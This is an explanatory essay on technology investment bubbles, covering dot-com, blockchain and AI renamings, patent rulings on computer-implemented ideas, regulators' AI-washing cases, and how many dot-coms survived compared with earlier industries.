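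Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson attributed the high prices of internet shares to overoptimistic public investors and limits on selling that kept pessimists out of the market. Someone who thinks a share is too expensive can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less, but this was difficult with internet shares. Founders and early backers had usually signed lock-up agreements not to sell for a period after the IPO, so optimists set the price. As the agreements expired in early 2000, the people who knew the companies best could sell, and prices fell.

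These accounts could all be partly right. Ofek and Richardson explain share prices, while the cascade explains what venture capitalists did, and a venture capitalist who expects the public to overpay has a good reason to join in even without believing the story. Pástor and Veronesi's argument is the hardest to reject, because a sufficiently uncertain future can justify almost any price, but it does less to explain why companies with such different prospects all spent money in the same way.

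Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) apply the logic of cascades to the wider economy. In their model, founders judge a new technology partly by whether their competitors are expanding. Each expansion encourages others, so investment climbs slowly and then crashes.

### The four conditions for a bubble

Studying only bubbles can't show what causes them, because the same conditions may be present when no bubble forms. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore compared 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, some with bubbles and some without, then tested their conclusions on 30 more recent ones, including the internet. They found four conditions that make a bubble more likely.

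The first condition is uncertainty about who will make money from the technology, and how. Radio was obviously useful in the early 1920s, but the profits might have gone to broadcasters or to the makers of radio sets. The second is the existence of "pure plays", publicly traded companies whose fortunes depend on the technology. The third is a story that leads many people to the same expectation, often after a striking event. Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic preceded 127 IPOs of aviation companies. The laser had no comparable event or story, and no boom and bust. The last is inexperienced investors. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% by 2000.

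Arc lighting, an early form of electric street lamp, attracted investors in both Cleveland and London, with different results. Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland in 1879, and the city's business elite funded his company. They mostly kept their shares, which outsiders could hardly buy. In London, the stock exchange listed small companies and settled trades only every two weeks, so people could buy shares they couldn't afford and hope to sell them before payment was due. British electrical companies registered £9 million of authorized capital in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May, the London company selling Brush's system lost £600,000 of its market value in three days.

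Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if many inexperienced investors bought in and a recognizable story accompanied it. These are also two of their four conditions, so the link between the conditions and bubbles is partly true by definition. A more informative test is whether the conditions also go with booms and busts, which Goldfarb and Kirsch define by prices alone. They say the conditions make a bubble more or less likely, and that one can form without all four. A later section applies the four conditions to AI.

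### What hot markets fund

Crowding into one kind of investment might simply mean that worse companies get money. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) tested this in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, using 12,285 American start-ups first funded by venture capital between 1985 and 2004. They measured how "hot" the market was by counting the other start-ups first funded in the same quarter, and followed the companies to 2010.

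Start-ups from hot quarters failed more often. The chance of bankruptcy was 35% for those from a fairly busy quarter (the 75th percentile), compared with 20% for those from a fairly quiet one (the 25th). But among companies that went public, those from the busier quarter were worth $54 million more at IPO. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Investors seem to have made riskier bets rather than merely lowered their standards, which should have made the successes smaller too.

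Share prices in a boom might have inflated the IPO values, so Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared companies that went public in the same year. Both results also held when they left out the quarters at the height of the internet bubble, and when they compared each investor's choices in hot markets with the same investor's choices in quieter ones. However, only experienced investors got the larger successes. Newer investors had about as many failures in hot markets, but no clear gain in the value of their winners.

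Exciting technologies could still both attract money and be risky. To separate the effect of money from that of the technology, the study used money raised by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and endowments often divide their money between buyout and venture funds without much regard to the start-ups on offer, so a good period for buyout funds tends to bring more money into venture capital as well. These increases also went with riskier start-ups. The test is convincing only if whatever attracts money to buyout funds is otherwise unrelated to the start-ups funded two years later.

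Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's explanation is what they call financing risk, the danger that a start-up will run out of money because no one funds its next round. In a made-up example, a start-up needs $5 million now and another $5 million later. After the first round, its backers will know whether the product works. There is a 20% chance that it will, which would make the company worth $60 million. If the second round is certain to be available, the first investment gains −5 + 0.2 × (60 − 5) = $6 million on average. If there is only a 40% chance that anyone will provide the second round, it loses $0.6 million on average. The backers could provide all $10 million at the start, but then they would be paying for the second half even if the product didn't work, and the expected gain would fall to $2 million.

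An investor therefore has a good reason to back unproven start-ups when others are doing so, even if those others know nothing, because the crowd improves the odds by making the next round easier to raise. In a cascade, by contrast, the crowd only seems to be informative.

The sociologist Mads Borup and colleagues argued in 2006 that promises about a technology attract the money and people needed to find out whether the promises are true. eToys could learn whether a giant online toy store would be profitable only by building one, and only people who already believed in the idea would pay for that. The company closed in March 2001, after they stopped paying.

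Broken promises can also hold back a technology that works. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, the crash of 1882 helped Britain's gas-lighting companies get a law through Parliament that slowed the spread of electric lighting, and London's streets stayed dark well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York were already lit.

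## What is it worth to add ".com", "blockchain" or "AI" to a name or a claim?

In the late 1990s, shares in companies that added ".com" to their names beat those of comparable companies by an average of 74% in the ten days around the announcement, according to *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001). But nearly all of the renamed companies were tiny, and studies of later labels suggest that such gains often fade.

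### The dot-com names

Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau found 147 changes to internet-related names between June 1998 and July 1999 and studied 95 of them. They matched the renamed companies with other internet companies and subtracted the matched companies' daily returns, because internet shares were rising anyway. The sum of these daily differences, called the cumulative abnormal return, averaged 53% over five days and 74% over ten.

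A new name often comes with a new strategy, so investors could have been reacting to news about the business. If so, the gains should have depended on how much business a company did online, but they were about the same for companies that did a lot and companies that did very little. This is good evidence that the name itself mattered, but it isn't conclusive, because a company with no internet business might have been announcing plans to start one. Ordinary name changes do little for a share price. *How Much Is Blockchain Related News Worth?* (Ji and Jiang, 2023) cites two older studies that found average gains of 1.6% over 21 days and 0.4% over two days, neither statistically significant.

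Almost all of the 95 companies traded over the counter, through dealers rather than on a stock exchange, and the cheapest shares gained the most. Percentage gains are unreliable for shares this cheap. If a dealer buys a share at 10 cents and sells it at 15 cents, and the last trade on Monday is a sale to the dealer and the last on Tuesday is a purchase from the dealer, the recorded price rises 50% although the dealer's prices haven't changed. The gains were also small in dollars, since a company worth $1 million that gains 74% adds only $740,000.

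Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau found no sign that the gains faded and described the increase in value as permanent. However, the companies they studied all changed their names at least seven months before the NASDAQ peaked in March 2000, so the study mostly covered a rising market. In *The history of company names*, the asset manager Winton looked at a longer period, 1997 to 2001, and found that ".com" companies sharply underperformed from a few months after the name change. Both findings could be right if the renamed companies kept their gains only while investors liked internet shares. Brown (2026) gives the same account in *A rose AI by any other name*.

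Companies noticed the reward and changed their names. City AM's *How 'blockchain' compares with 'dotcom' in the company name game* reports 13 dot-com renamings in 1998, 126 in 1999 and 36 in 2000. By the end of 2001, 57 companies had removed "dotcom" from their names.

Investors also rewarded companies for dropping ".com" after the crash. These companies earned a cumulative abnormal return of about 64% over the sixty days around the announcement, according to a 2005 paper by Cooper, Rau and other colleagues, which Rau summarizes in *Name Changes*. It's hard to see how adding and removing the same word could both improve a business. The simpler explanation is that managers moved toward whatever investors liked at the time, and investors went along. Some of the companies may really have been leaving the internet business, though, which could have been good news after 2000.

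A third paper by Cooper, Rau and Huseyin Gulen looked at mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares. Some funds renamed themselves after a fashionable investment style or dropped an unfashionable one from their names. In the year before the change, investors withdrew about 5% more than expected. In the year after, they put in about 30% more than expected, although the funds' performance did not improve.

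### From "tronics" to blockchain

The practice is older than the internet. The economist Burton Malkiel described a "tronics boom" between 1959 and 1962, when companies selling shares for the first time put some version of "electronics" in their names. American Music Guild, which sold phonograph records and players door to door, changed its name to Space-Tone before going public, and its shares rose from 2 to 14 within weeks. Malkiel doesn't give an average for all such companies, and one whose shares didn't rise would be a less memorable example.

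Researchers have studied the blockchain names of 2017 and 2018 much more closely. Ji and Jiang followed 23 US-listed companies that announced a move into blockchain or took a blockchain name. The average abnormal return was 81% over the announcement day and the day after. The shares had already gained 43% in the 14 trading days before the announcement. Either news leaked or companies chose to announce when their shares were rising, which was easy while bitcoin was rising fast.

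News of a name change leaked in at least one case, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Long Island Iced Tea became Long Blockchain in December 2017, and its shares nearly tripled. In 2021 the SEC accused three people of insider trading on the news. It alleged that one of them bought 35,000 shares the day before the announcement and sold them within two hours of it, making more than $160,000. Long Blockchain sold its drinks business in 2019, after the NASDAQ exchange had moved to delist it.

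Ji and Jiang also report that companies that changed their names gained 148% over the two days, compared with 71% for companies that made an announcement without changing their names. This gap is not a clean measure of what a name is worth, because the study's group averages are consistent only if three of the 23 companies changed their names. One of those three gained 286% and was already in the blockchain business.

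The other two had no earlier blockchain business, and their abnormal return from the 61st to the 250th trading day was −172%. The loss can exceed 100% because this method adds up daily percentages. For example, a share that halves on each of three days loses 87.5% of its value, but its daily returns add up to −150%. Across all 23 companies, the abnormal return over the same period was −25%, although Ji and Jiang say that all of them were still above their starting prices after a year.

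Larger samples show smaller gains. *I am a blockchain too*, which covers 713 announcements by companies around the world, found an average abnormal return of about 5% on the day of the announcement. The return was higher for American companies, for small ones and for announcements made in late 2017 and early 2018. Ji and Jiang found their companies through Bloomberg, Reuters and similar news services, which are more likely to cover a company whose shares have just doubled, so the 5% is probably a better estimate of what a typical announcement was worth.

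Most studies found that the gains faded. *Blockchain hysteria* (Jain and Jain, 2019) found that companies that added "blockchain" or "bitcoin" to their names had positive abnormal returns for two months after the change and negative ones five months after it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Riding the Mania of Blockchain* (2019) summarizes a study by Stephanie Cheng and three colleagues of 82 companies' first blockchain filings with the SEC. They classed 77% of the companies as "speculative" because they had made no serious commitment to the technology. These companies' shares jumped and then lost most of the gain within 30 days, while the shares of companies with a track record in blockchain hardly moved.

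*Blockchain speculation or value creation* found that the first public news of a blockchain investment raised share prices by about 13% on average, and that the gains reversed over the next three months. But when the investment was well advanced, or later showed up in the company's accounts, the initial rise was larger and little or none of it reversed. Cheng and colleagues probably saw no reaction to established companies because investors already knew about their projects by the time the filing appeared. If so, the two studies agree that real investment can raise a company's value and that vague promises raise it only briefly.

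*The Impact of Blockchain Related Name Changes on Corporate Performance*, by Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, identified 31 companies that took crypto-related names between 2015 and 2019, most of which changed nothing else.

### AI names and the shoe company

In *Name changes as a bubble symptom*, Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, counted 33 AI renamings on the main American exchanges between the start of 2023 and April 2026: four in 2023, seven in 2024, 17 in 2025 and five in the first months of 2026. This is fewer than the 147 dot-com changes in 14 months, but he left out the over-the-counter market, where almost all of the dot-com companies in the 2001 study traded. On the main exchanges, AI renamings seem to be at least as common as dot-com renamings were.

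Lamont knew of no spectacular gains from the changes before April 2026. The Singing Machine Company, which made karaoke equipment, bought an AI logistics business in September 2024 and became Algorhythm Holdings. Its shares fell more than 37% that month, according to Reuters' *US companies that jumped ship to tech, AI businesses over the years* (2026), and lost value in both 2024 and 2025.

Allbirds, a maker of wool sneakers, went public in 2021 at a valuation of $4.1 billion and was worth about $22 million by April 2026. That month it announced that it would sell its shoe business for $39 million, rent out AI chips, and call itself NewBird AI. Its shares rose 582% in a day, which took its value to about $148 million. Myseum, a social media company with annual revenue of $550 according to Lamont, then renamed itself Myseum.AI, and its shares rose 129%.

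Allbirds shares rose from about $2 to more than $24 at one point, then fell below $10 by the end of the month. Axios' *With Allbirds AI pivot, a familiar strategy takes flight* (2026) reports that the investment bank William Blair attributed the jump to hype, automated trading that buys whatever is rising, and the small number of shares available to trade. Lamont adds that amateur investors rally more easily around a household name, which Allbirds already was.

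In June the company changed its name again, to Smartbird. It hired Nadia Carlsten, who had run Denmark's national AI computing center, as chief executive, and doubled its planned financing to $100 million. *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company still had no customers or data centers. The shares rose more than 50% that morning before falling back.

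Anyone who bought and sold at the right moments made money, but the lasting benefit to a company is that it can raise money on better terms. Suppose a company sells $50 million of new shares. If investors value it at $22 million beforehand, the new shareholders will own 69% of it (50/72). If investors value it at $148 million, the new shareholders will own 25% (50/198). Finance scholars call it "catering" when managers give the stock market whatever it currently overpays for. For a company that has lost its original business, selling shares this way may be the only way left to pay for a new one.

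Lamont doubts that investors had learned enough to justify the size of the jump. He points out that a popular word can raise the share price of companies that have announced nothing. In late 2024, when investors became excited about quantum computing, shares in several companies with "quantum" in their names rose sharply even though the companies did not make quantum computers. Shares in Greenland Technologies, a New Jersey industrial machinery company, rose and fell with news about the territory of Greenland.

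Estimates for AI renamings are rougher than those for dot-com and blockchain renamings. Farran (2026), in *AI Rebrands*, counts at least 28 American-listed companies that have renamed themselves or turned toward AI since the start of 2023. At their highest points, they were together worth $8.7 billion more than in the week before the change, a rise of 106%. By July 2026, more than half of that gain had gone, and seven of the companies were worth less than before the change. The 106% overstates the effect of the label because it measures each company at its own highest point, and almost any share that moves up and down will at some time trade above where it started. The figure also doesn't allow for the rise in other AI shares over the same years.

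GMT8 Press' *As soon as a name change, will it take off?* reports an analysis by unnamed researchers of 870 companies that had changed their names since 2017. The median share was down 2% after a month, the average was down 18% after a year, and about two-thirds of the companies underperformed. Most of these were not AI names. Struggling companies are also probably more likely to change their names, so the new names may not have caused the losses.

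A company can also succeed after changing its name and business. CoreWeave began in 2017 by mining ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and later turned to renting out computing power for AI. It went public in 2025 at a value of $23 billion, and its shares rose more than 85% that year. Farran finds former crypto miners the most convincing of the companies that moved into AI, because big technology companies want their infrastructure. Allbirds, by contrast, sold shoes before 2026.

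### Does adding a computer make an invention?

A US patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention until 20 years after the application. A founder who could patent "X on the internet" might therefore keep rivals out of the whole market for it, and American courts have spent more than 25 years deciding whether such patents are allowed.

Applications for patents on internet business methods soared after the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, allowed patents on business methods in *State Street Bank v. Signature Financial Group* (1998). Signature had patented a computer system that let several mutual funds pool their investments and calculated each fund's share of the pool every day. The bank argued that this was only arithmetic and a way of doing business. The court upheld this kind of patent because the calculation produced "a useful, concrete and tangible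 result", namely a share price.

The most famous of these patents covered Amazon's "1-Click" ordering, which lets returning customers buy with one click because the store has saved their address and card. Amazon received the patent in September 1999 and sued Barnes & Noble the next month. That December, during the Christmas shopping season, a court ordered Barnes & Noble to stop offering its own one-click checkout, so it had to add a step. In 2001 the Federal Circuit lifted the order because it had serious doubts about whether the idea was new, and the companies settled in 2002. By then Apple had paid for a license. The patent expired in 2017.

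In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court largely ruled out patents that add only an ordinary computer to an old idea. Alice had patented a way of using a computer as a trusted go-between in financial trades, so that neither side could fail to pay after the other had paid. Under the court's test, a judge asks whether a patent is aimed at an abstract idea, such as a long-established business practice, and if so, whether the rest of the patent adds something inventive. Using a go-between was an old idea, and doing it on an ordinary computer added nothing inventive, so Alice lost.

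*Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025) raised almost the same question about AI. Recentive had patented the use of machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, to schedule live events and to decide which programs television stations should show in which cities. People had long done both jobs by hand. Recentive did not claim to have invented a new kind of machine learning, but argued that using it in this field was new and that its software kept improving as more data came in. The Federal Circuit answered that all machine learning improves in this way, and that applying a standard method to a new field is not an invention. It also held that doing the job faster than a person was not enough.

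The court left room for patents on better machine learning. In September 2025, the patent office decided *Ex parte Desjardins*, an appeal over a method of training a model on new tasks without making it forget earlier ones. A panel that included the office's director reversed an earlier finding that the method was just an abstract calculation, because the method improved how the model itself worked. The office later told its examiners to treat the decision as binding, though it does not bind the courts.

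Under these rulings, a start-up may be able to patent a better way of training or running a model, but probably not the idea of using a model to do X. This helps founders who enter a market late and hurts those who enter first. A later section covers whether patents helped dot-coms survive.

### When the AI is missing

In the United States, a company can legally change its name to something fashionable or announce a plan that may fail, but it can't legally lie to investors or customers about what a product does. In 2018, Jay Clayton, then chairman of the SEC, told Congress that nobody should take a blockchain name and sell shares on the hype without a real business plan. Regulators now pursue similar conduct as AI washing, which means false or inflated claims to use AI.

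| Company and date | What it claimed | What the authorities found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser (SEC, March 2024) | Its AI used clients' own data to choose investments | It had no such system | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, investment adviser (SEC, March 2024) | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
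| DoNotPay, legal service (Federal Trade Commission, September 2024) | It offered a "robot lawyer" | It had never tested whether the service matched a human lawyer | $193,000 payment |
| accessiBe, website software (Federal Trade Commission, January 2025) | Its AI could make any website meet accessibility standards for disabled users | It could not | $1 million payment |
| Presto Automation, restaurant technology (SEC, January 2025) | Its AI made human order-takers unnecessary at drive-throughs | People had to step in on most orders | No penalty |
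| Workado, AI-text detector (Federal Trade Commission, April 2025) | It was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text | Order to stop making unsupported claims |

These penalties are small compared with the money an AI label can raise. Delphia and Presto described technology that they didn't have or that didn't do the work, while Workado had a real detector that did little better than chance on ordinary text. Claims like Workado's are probably much more common, because a founder can make one after a good demonstration without knowing that it is false. Not knowing is a poor defense before the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which requires companies to have evidence for a claim before they advertise it.

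Prosecutors have charged founders who they believe lied to raise money. Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase on any website with one tap. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York announced an indictment alleging that its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI made the purchases. According to prosecutors, AI completed effectively none of them, and contractors in the Philippines entered the orders by hand. Nate ran out of money and sold its assets in January 2023, and the investors lost nearly everything.

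By 2025, OpenAI and others were selling AI agents that could fill in an online checkout form. So Nate's idea was possible, but the company tried it several years before models were good enough. The fact that a technology works later is no defense to a charge of having lied about it earlier.

The collapse of Builder.ai, a London company often given as a second example, had less to do with fake AI than people think. The company said that an AI assistant called Natasha made ordering an app as easy as ordering a pizza, and it raised more than $450 million from backers including Microsoft. In 2019, when the company was still called Engineer.ai, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that human engineers did most of the work the company attributed to AI. The company kept growing for another six years. In May 2025 a lender seized most of its cash, and it became insolvent. It had cut its estimate of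 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million.

A story then spread online that Natasha had been 700 engineers in India pretending to be a chatbot. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, interviewed former employees and found that the story was wrong. Builder.ai employed many developers to write its customers' apps, and a small team also built real AI tools on top of other companies' models. The company's false revenue figures did more to ruin it than its exaggerated claims about Natasha.

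## What became of the companies that put X on the internet?

About half of the dot-coms that started selling something were still running in 2004, according to the most careful study of them. But when strategy+business informally asked people what share had failed, the usual answer was around 90%.

Share prices probably explain why these companies are remembered as failures. The NASDAQ reached 5,132 on March 10, 2000, about five times its level in August 1995. By September 23, 2002, it had fallen 77%, to 1,185, and shareholders had lost $4.4 trillion. More than 100,000 dot-com employees lost their jobs between October 2000 and July 2001. But a company can keep serving customers after its shares collapse, and most internet start-ups never had publicly traded shares.

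### How many survived

To avoid studying only famous internet start-ups, Goldfarb and colleagues used the files of a single venture capital fund. The fund opened in the northeastern United States in 1999 with $75 million and received more than 2,600 pitches. The study used 1,142 of these, and most of the ventures never got venture capital from anyone.

Of the 1,142 pitches, 1,003 were for businesses that planned to earn money through the internet. The founders of 205 of these never opened a website with something for sale, and ten more had incomplete records. Of the remaining 788 firms, 376 (48%) still offered their service in 2004. The firms were different ages by then, but about 53% lasted five years from the year they launched.

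Small companies rarely announce that they have closed, so the researchers used company websites to identify exits. When a site had vanished, they used the Internet Archive, which has stored copies of web pages since 1996, to find out when it last worked. Some addresses still worked but belonged to someone else, which the researchers could usually tell by comparing the site with the original business plan. Other sites were still online but had not changed since the 1990s, and the researchers dated those exits to the last change. In 63 cases the owner had blocked both the site and its archived copies. The study counted these as exits and gave them random dates between 2000 and 2004. If all 63 companies were still operating, the survival rate would be 56%.

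Goldfarb and colleagues counted an acquired firm as a survivor if the buyer still offered the service and the purchase came before any bankruptcy. This makes sense as a test of whether people still wanted the service, but less sense if the purchase was a rescue. Peapod, an online grocer, was running out of money in 2000 when the Dutch supermarket group Ahold bought 51% of it for $73 million. Goldfarb and colleagues tried to find out which of the 57 acquired firms in their sample had been in similar trouble, but the companies had announced every deal as good news.

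The share of survivors therefore depends on who is in the count:

| Starting group | Bought firms count as survivors | Bought firms count as exits |
|---|---|---|
| 788 launched internet firms | 48% | 40% |
| 993 pitched internet ideas, including the 205 never launched | 38% | 32% |

An investor listening to a pitch should use the second row, because some founders will never launch, while a customer choosing a supplier already in business should use the first.

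The exit rate was still rising when the study ended. It was 6% in 2000, 13% to 15% in each of the next three years, and 19% in 2004. Firms that launched in 2000 did worst, with 65% gone by the end of 2004, compared with 42% of those that launched in 1998.

*Survival and growth of Silicon Valley high-tech businesses born in 2000* (Luo and Mann, 2011) used government payroll records to follow a different group, of about 2,600 firms, for longer. After nine years, 17.1% were still alive, compared with 28% of a typical group of Silicon Valley high-tech firms. Luo and Mann then estimated that 16.4% of a typical group would have survived the same years with the same mix of industries. By that measure, firms born at the height of the boom were no weaker than others. However, those years included the dot-com crash, so the adjustment removes part of the damage one might want to measure.

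### Compared with cars, tires, televisions and penicillin

Goldfarb and colleagues compared the survival rate with rates from four earlier new industries, using figures from a 1995 doctoral thesis by Kenneth Simons. New industries often go through a "shakeout", a short period in which an unusually large share of firms close. The study gives separate rates for the shakeouts in cars and tires.

| Industry | Period | Average exit rate per year |
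|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1900–1909 | 15% |
| Cars, shakeout | 1910–1911 | 21% |
| Tires | 1905–1920 | 10% |
| Tires, shakeout | 1921 | 30% |
| Tires | 1922–1931 | 19% |
| Televisions | 1950–1952 | 15% |
| Penicillin | 1943–1954 | 5.6% |
| Dot-coms | 2000–2004 | 14% |

Dot-coms closed about as fast as early carmakers and television makers, and much faster than penicillin producers. The comparison may be a little unfair to dot-coms because their figures include no firms that launched after 2001. New firms seldom close in their first year (only 3% did in this study), so a steady supply of them lowers an industry's exit rate. Leaving out later entrants in the same way would at least double the exit rate for television makers.

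Another bias works in the opposite direction. Founders pitched the fund between 1998 and 2002, so a firm that launched in 1998 and closed in 1999 is in the files only if it pitched before closing. This probably makes the exit rates for the early years too low, and the bias favors the older firms most.

How well the dot-coms did also depends on what they are compared with. About two-thirds of new American manufacturers survive five years, compared with 53% of the dot-coms. Goldfarb and colleagues considered that comparison unfair because building a factory takes much more money than opening a website. In the late 1990s, only 39% of independent restaurants lasted three years, according to strategy+business, compared with about 75% of the dot-coms.

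Using one fund's files is a less serious weakness than it may seem. About a tenth of the firms had raised money from other venture capitalists, and they had raised similar amounts in a similar number of rounds to venture-backed technology companies in general. If anything, the files contained too many weak companies. This comparison doesn't cover founders who never looked for venture capital, such as someone selling antiques online from home.

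### Other counts

How takeovers are counted matters much more among companies that went public. Kauffman and Wang (2008), in *Tuning into the digital channel*, tracked 130 internet companies that went public between 1996 and 2005. By the middle of 2006, 25 had gone bankrupt or closed, 63 had merged or been bought, and 42 remained. The survival rate is 81% if takeovers count as survival and 32% if they don't. Kauffman and Wang suggested treating a takeover as a failure if the company's sales had fallen by at least 20% over the previous year. They also cited a count of about 5,000 internet companies that "shut down or were acquired" between 2000 and 2003, a figure that people often repeat as 5,000 failures.

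Online marketplaces where businesses bought from one another were a popular idea of the period. Tim Laseter and Christopher Capers listed 1,802 of them in early 2001 and checked about 1,100 the following year. They report in strategy+business' *E-Marketplace Survival Strategies* that 45% had failed and 7% had merged or been sold. More than 200 web addresses no longer existed. The roughly 700 marketplaces they did not classify may well have failed at a higher rate.

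In 2007 Laseter and other colleagues reported that 55% of nearly 2,000 marketplaces had stayed active for at least two years after September 2002. But 45% had already failed by mid-2002, so if both figures are right, hardly any closed over the next two years. It seems more likely that the later figure partly repeats the earlier one. Either way, about half failed, which agrees with the results for dot-coms in general.

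The marketplaces that did best were often the least ambitious. Laseter and Capers give the example of promotional goods, such as golf balls with a company's logo. Salespeople used to travel with samples, but a website lets customers upload a logo and see it on the ball. Only 21% of marketplaces owned by a group of established companies in an industry failed, perhaps because the owners were also customers. *Through the service operations strategy looking glass* (Rosenzweig, Laseter and Roth, 2011), a later statistical study of 854 marketplaces, confirmed that such ownership helped, although not for the first of these groups to enter an industry.

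Many online exchanges promised to cut purchasing costs by making suppliers compete on price. The websites did what their founders had promised, but few suppliers or buyers wanted it. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Surviving the Shakeout*, suppliers didn't want to compete on price alone, and buyers stayed with their usual suppliers for the service.

### Did the money help?

Companies that raised more money did not clearly survive more often. Among the 788 dot-coms, 47% of those with no outside funding survived, compared with 41% of those that raised up to $1.1 million, 43% of those that raised $1.2 million to $9.2 million, and 49% of those that raised $9.4 million to $25 million. The rate was 67% for the 40 firms that raised more than $25 million, but most of them had launched early, when survival rates were higher for all firms. Their advantage was no longer statistically significant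 once Goldfarb and colleagues accounted for when firms launched.

This is surprising because venture capitalists are supposed to pick better companies and then help them, so the companies they fund should survive more often even if the money itself does nothing. One explanation is that the money came with pressure to follow the Get Big Fast strategy, which did enough harm to cancel the benefits. Another is that venture capitalists sometimes close a company that could have supported its founder comfortably but would never have repaid their investment.

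Money may still have made a difference. In one of the study's estimates, venture-backed firms were 23% less likely to exit in a given year, though with only 113 such firms, a gap that size could easily be due to chance. In Luo and Mann's data, 29% of firms that started with at least 50 employees survived, compared with 17% of small ones.

A dot-com's survival did not mean that its investors had done well. Only 61 of the 376 surviving dot-coms ranked among the 100,000 most visited websites. ClickZ's *Dot-com Era Start-Ups Still Feeling Woes* reports that investors had put $15.3 billion into start-ups founded since 1999 that had already closed. Venture capital's overall gain on dot-coms, described earlier, came from a few successes. Hendershott's *Net value* (2004) credits these to investors who spotted the best opportunities early, rather than to companies being first in their markets.

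### Were there too few dot-coms?

Goldfarb and colleagues used the survival rate to support their claim that too few internet companies entered. Belief in first-mover advantage kept some founders out, and heavy spending by large start-ups would also have raised programmers' wages, making small ventures more expensive. The companies that did enter would then have faced little competition, so more of them would have survived. Exit rates should have been unusually high if the boom had tempted thousands of people into hopeless businesses, but they weren't.

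In *Research Sheds New Light on Dot-com Bust* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2006), Goldfarb says that many dot-com ideas were sound, and Kirsch blames the companies' spending strategy rather than what they were selling. Laseter and Kirsch argued in *strategy+business* that twice as many start-ups might have meant a higher failure rate, but also more businesses that worked.

The survival rate is the only data behind this argument, as Goldfarb and colleagues admit, and it could have other causes. A website costs little to keep running, and 59% of the firms had no outside investors who could force them to close. A founder with a day job could keep a tiny business going for years. The argument is plausible for markets where one company spent enormous sums, such as groceries.

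### Groceries: Webvan and FreshDirect

Webvan, founded in 1996, began delivering groceries around San Francisco in June 1999 from a highly automated warehouse in Oakland. In the first half of that year, it had revenue of $395,000 and lost $35.1 million. That summer, soon after the Oakland warehouse opened, it signed a $1 billion contract with the construction company Bechtel to build 26 more like it. It went public in November, and investors valued it at about $8 billion on the first day of trading.

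Webvan built three warehouses, each of which could sell as much as 18 supermarkets, but they ran at only 30% to 40% of capacity. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warehouse costs $30 million a year to run however busy it is, and can fill three million orders a year. At full capacity, the warehouse adds $10 to the cost of each order. At 35% of capacity, it adds about $29. If the company has $25 left from a typical order after paying for the food, the full warehouse leaves $15 for the driver, the van and everything else, while the emptier one loses about $4 before any of those costs. Webvan filed for bankruptcy in July 2001.

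FreshDirect started delivering in New York in 2002, about a year later, so the internet had hardly changed. It served the city from one site in Queens, just across the river from Manhattan. Its founders prepared much of the food to order, an idea they borrowed from Dell, which assembled each computer after the customer had ordered it. By 2006, FreshDirect had 250,000 customers and estimated annual sales of $150 million, and it had recently become profitable, according to strategy+business.

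The obvious difference is pace. FreshDirect could correct its mistakes in one warehouse, while Webvan had committed to repeating its mistakes in others. But New York is an unusually good place to deliver groceries, because customers live close together, many have no car, and their local supermarkets are often small and expensive. A company that grew slowly in a spread-out city might have failed as well, and we can't tell from one pair of companies how much the location mattered. Kirsch also co-wrote the article comparing them, so the pair was probably chosen because it suited his argument against Get Big Fast.

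FreshDirect's success was modest. Ahold Delhaize, the successor to the company that had rescued Peapod, bought it with an investment firm in 2021 for about $300 million, or about a twenty-fifth of Webvan's market value on its first day of trading. Ahold Delhaize sold FreshDirect to the Turkish delivery company Getir in 2023.

Part of Webvan's idea did become valuable. Mick Mountz, a former Webvan employee, founded Kiva Systems in 2003 to build robots that carry shelves to warehouse workers. Amazon bought Kiva for $775 million in 2012 and put the robots in its own warehouses, which already handled enough orders to justify the cost.

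### Pet supplies: Pets.com and Chewy

Pets.com opened in late 1998, and Amazon bought about half of it the following year. Between February and September 1999 it had sales of $619,000 and spent $11.8 million on advertising. It was selling goods for about a third of what it had paid for them. In January 2000 it spent a reported $1.2 million on a Super Bowl commercial starring its sock puppet mascot. It raised $82.5 million from its IPO in February and announced in November that it was closing. Its shares fell from $11 in the IPO to 19 cents on the day of the announcement. By then investors had put in about $300 million.

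Pet food is heavy and cheap, so shipping costs a lot relative to its price. In another made-up example, a retailer buys a bag of dog food for $24, sells it for $30 and pays $10 to deliver it. It loses $4 on every bag, so its losses grow as it gains customers. If better shipping rates cut the delivery cost to $4, the retailer makes $2 a bag. If it spent $80 on advertising to win a customer, it would still need 40 orders from that customer to recover the money.

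Ryan Cohen and Michael Day started Chewy, an online pet food store, in 2011. Online sales had grown from about 1% of American retail sales in 2000 to about 5%, so Chewy didn't have to persuade people to shop online. It began by paying another company to store and ship the goods, and opened its own warehouses once it had plenty of orders. It also encouraged customers to schedule regular deliveries, which suits pet food because pets eat it at a steady rate. These orders made up about two-thirds of its sales by the time it went public in 2019.

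Pets.com's failure may have made it harder for Chewy to raise money. Chewy's co-founder Ryan Cohen has said that more than 100 investors turned him down before Volition Capital put in $15 million in 2013. In 2017 the pet store chain PetSmart, which had bought the Pets.com web address in 2000, bought Chewy for a reported $3.35 billion.

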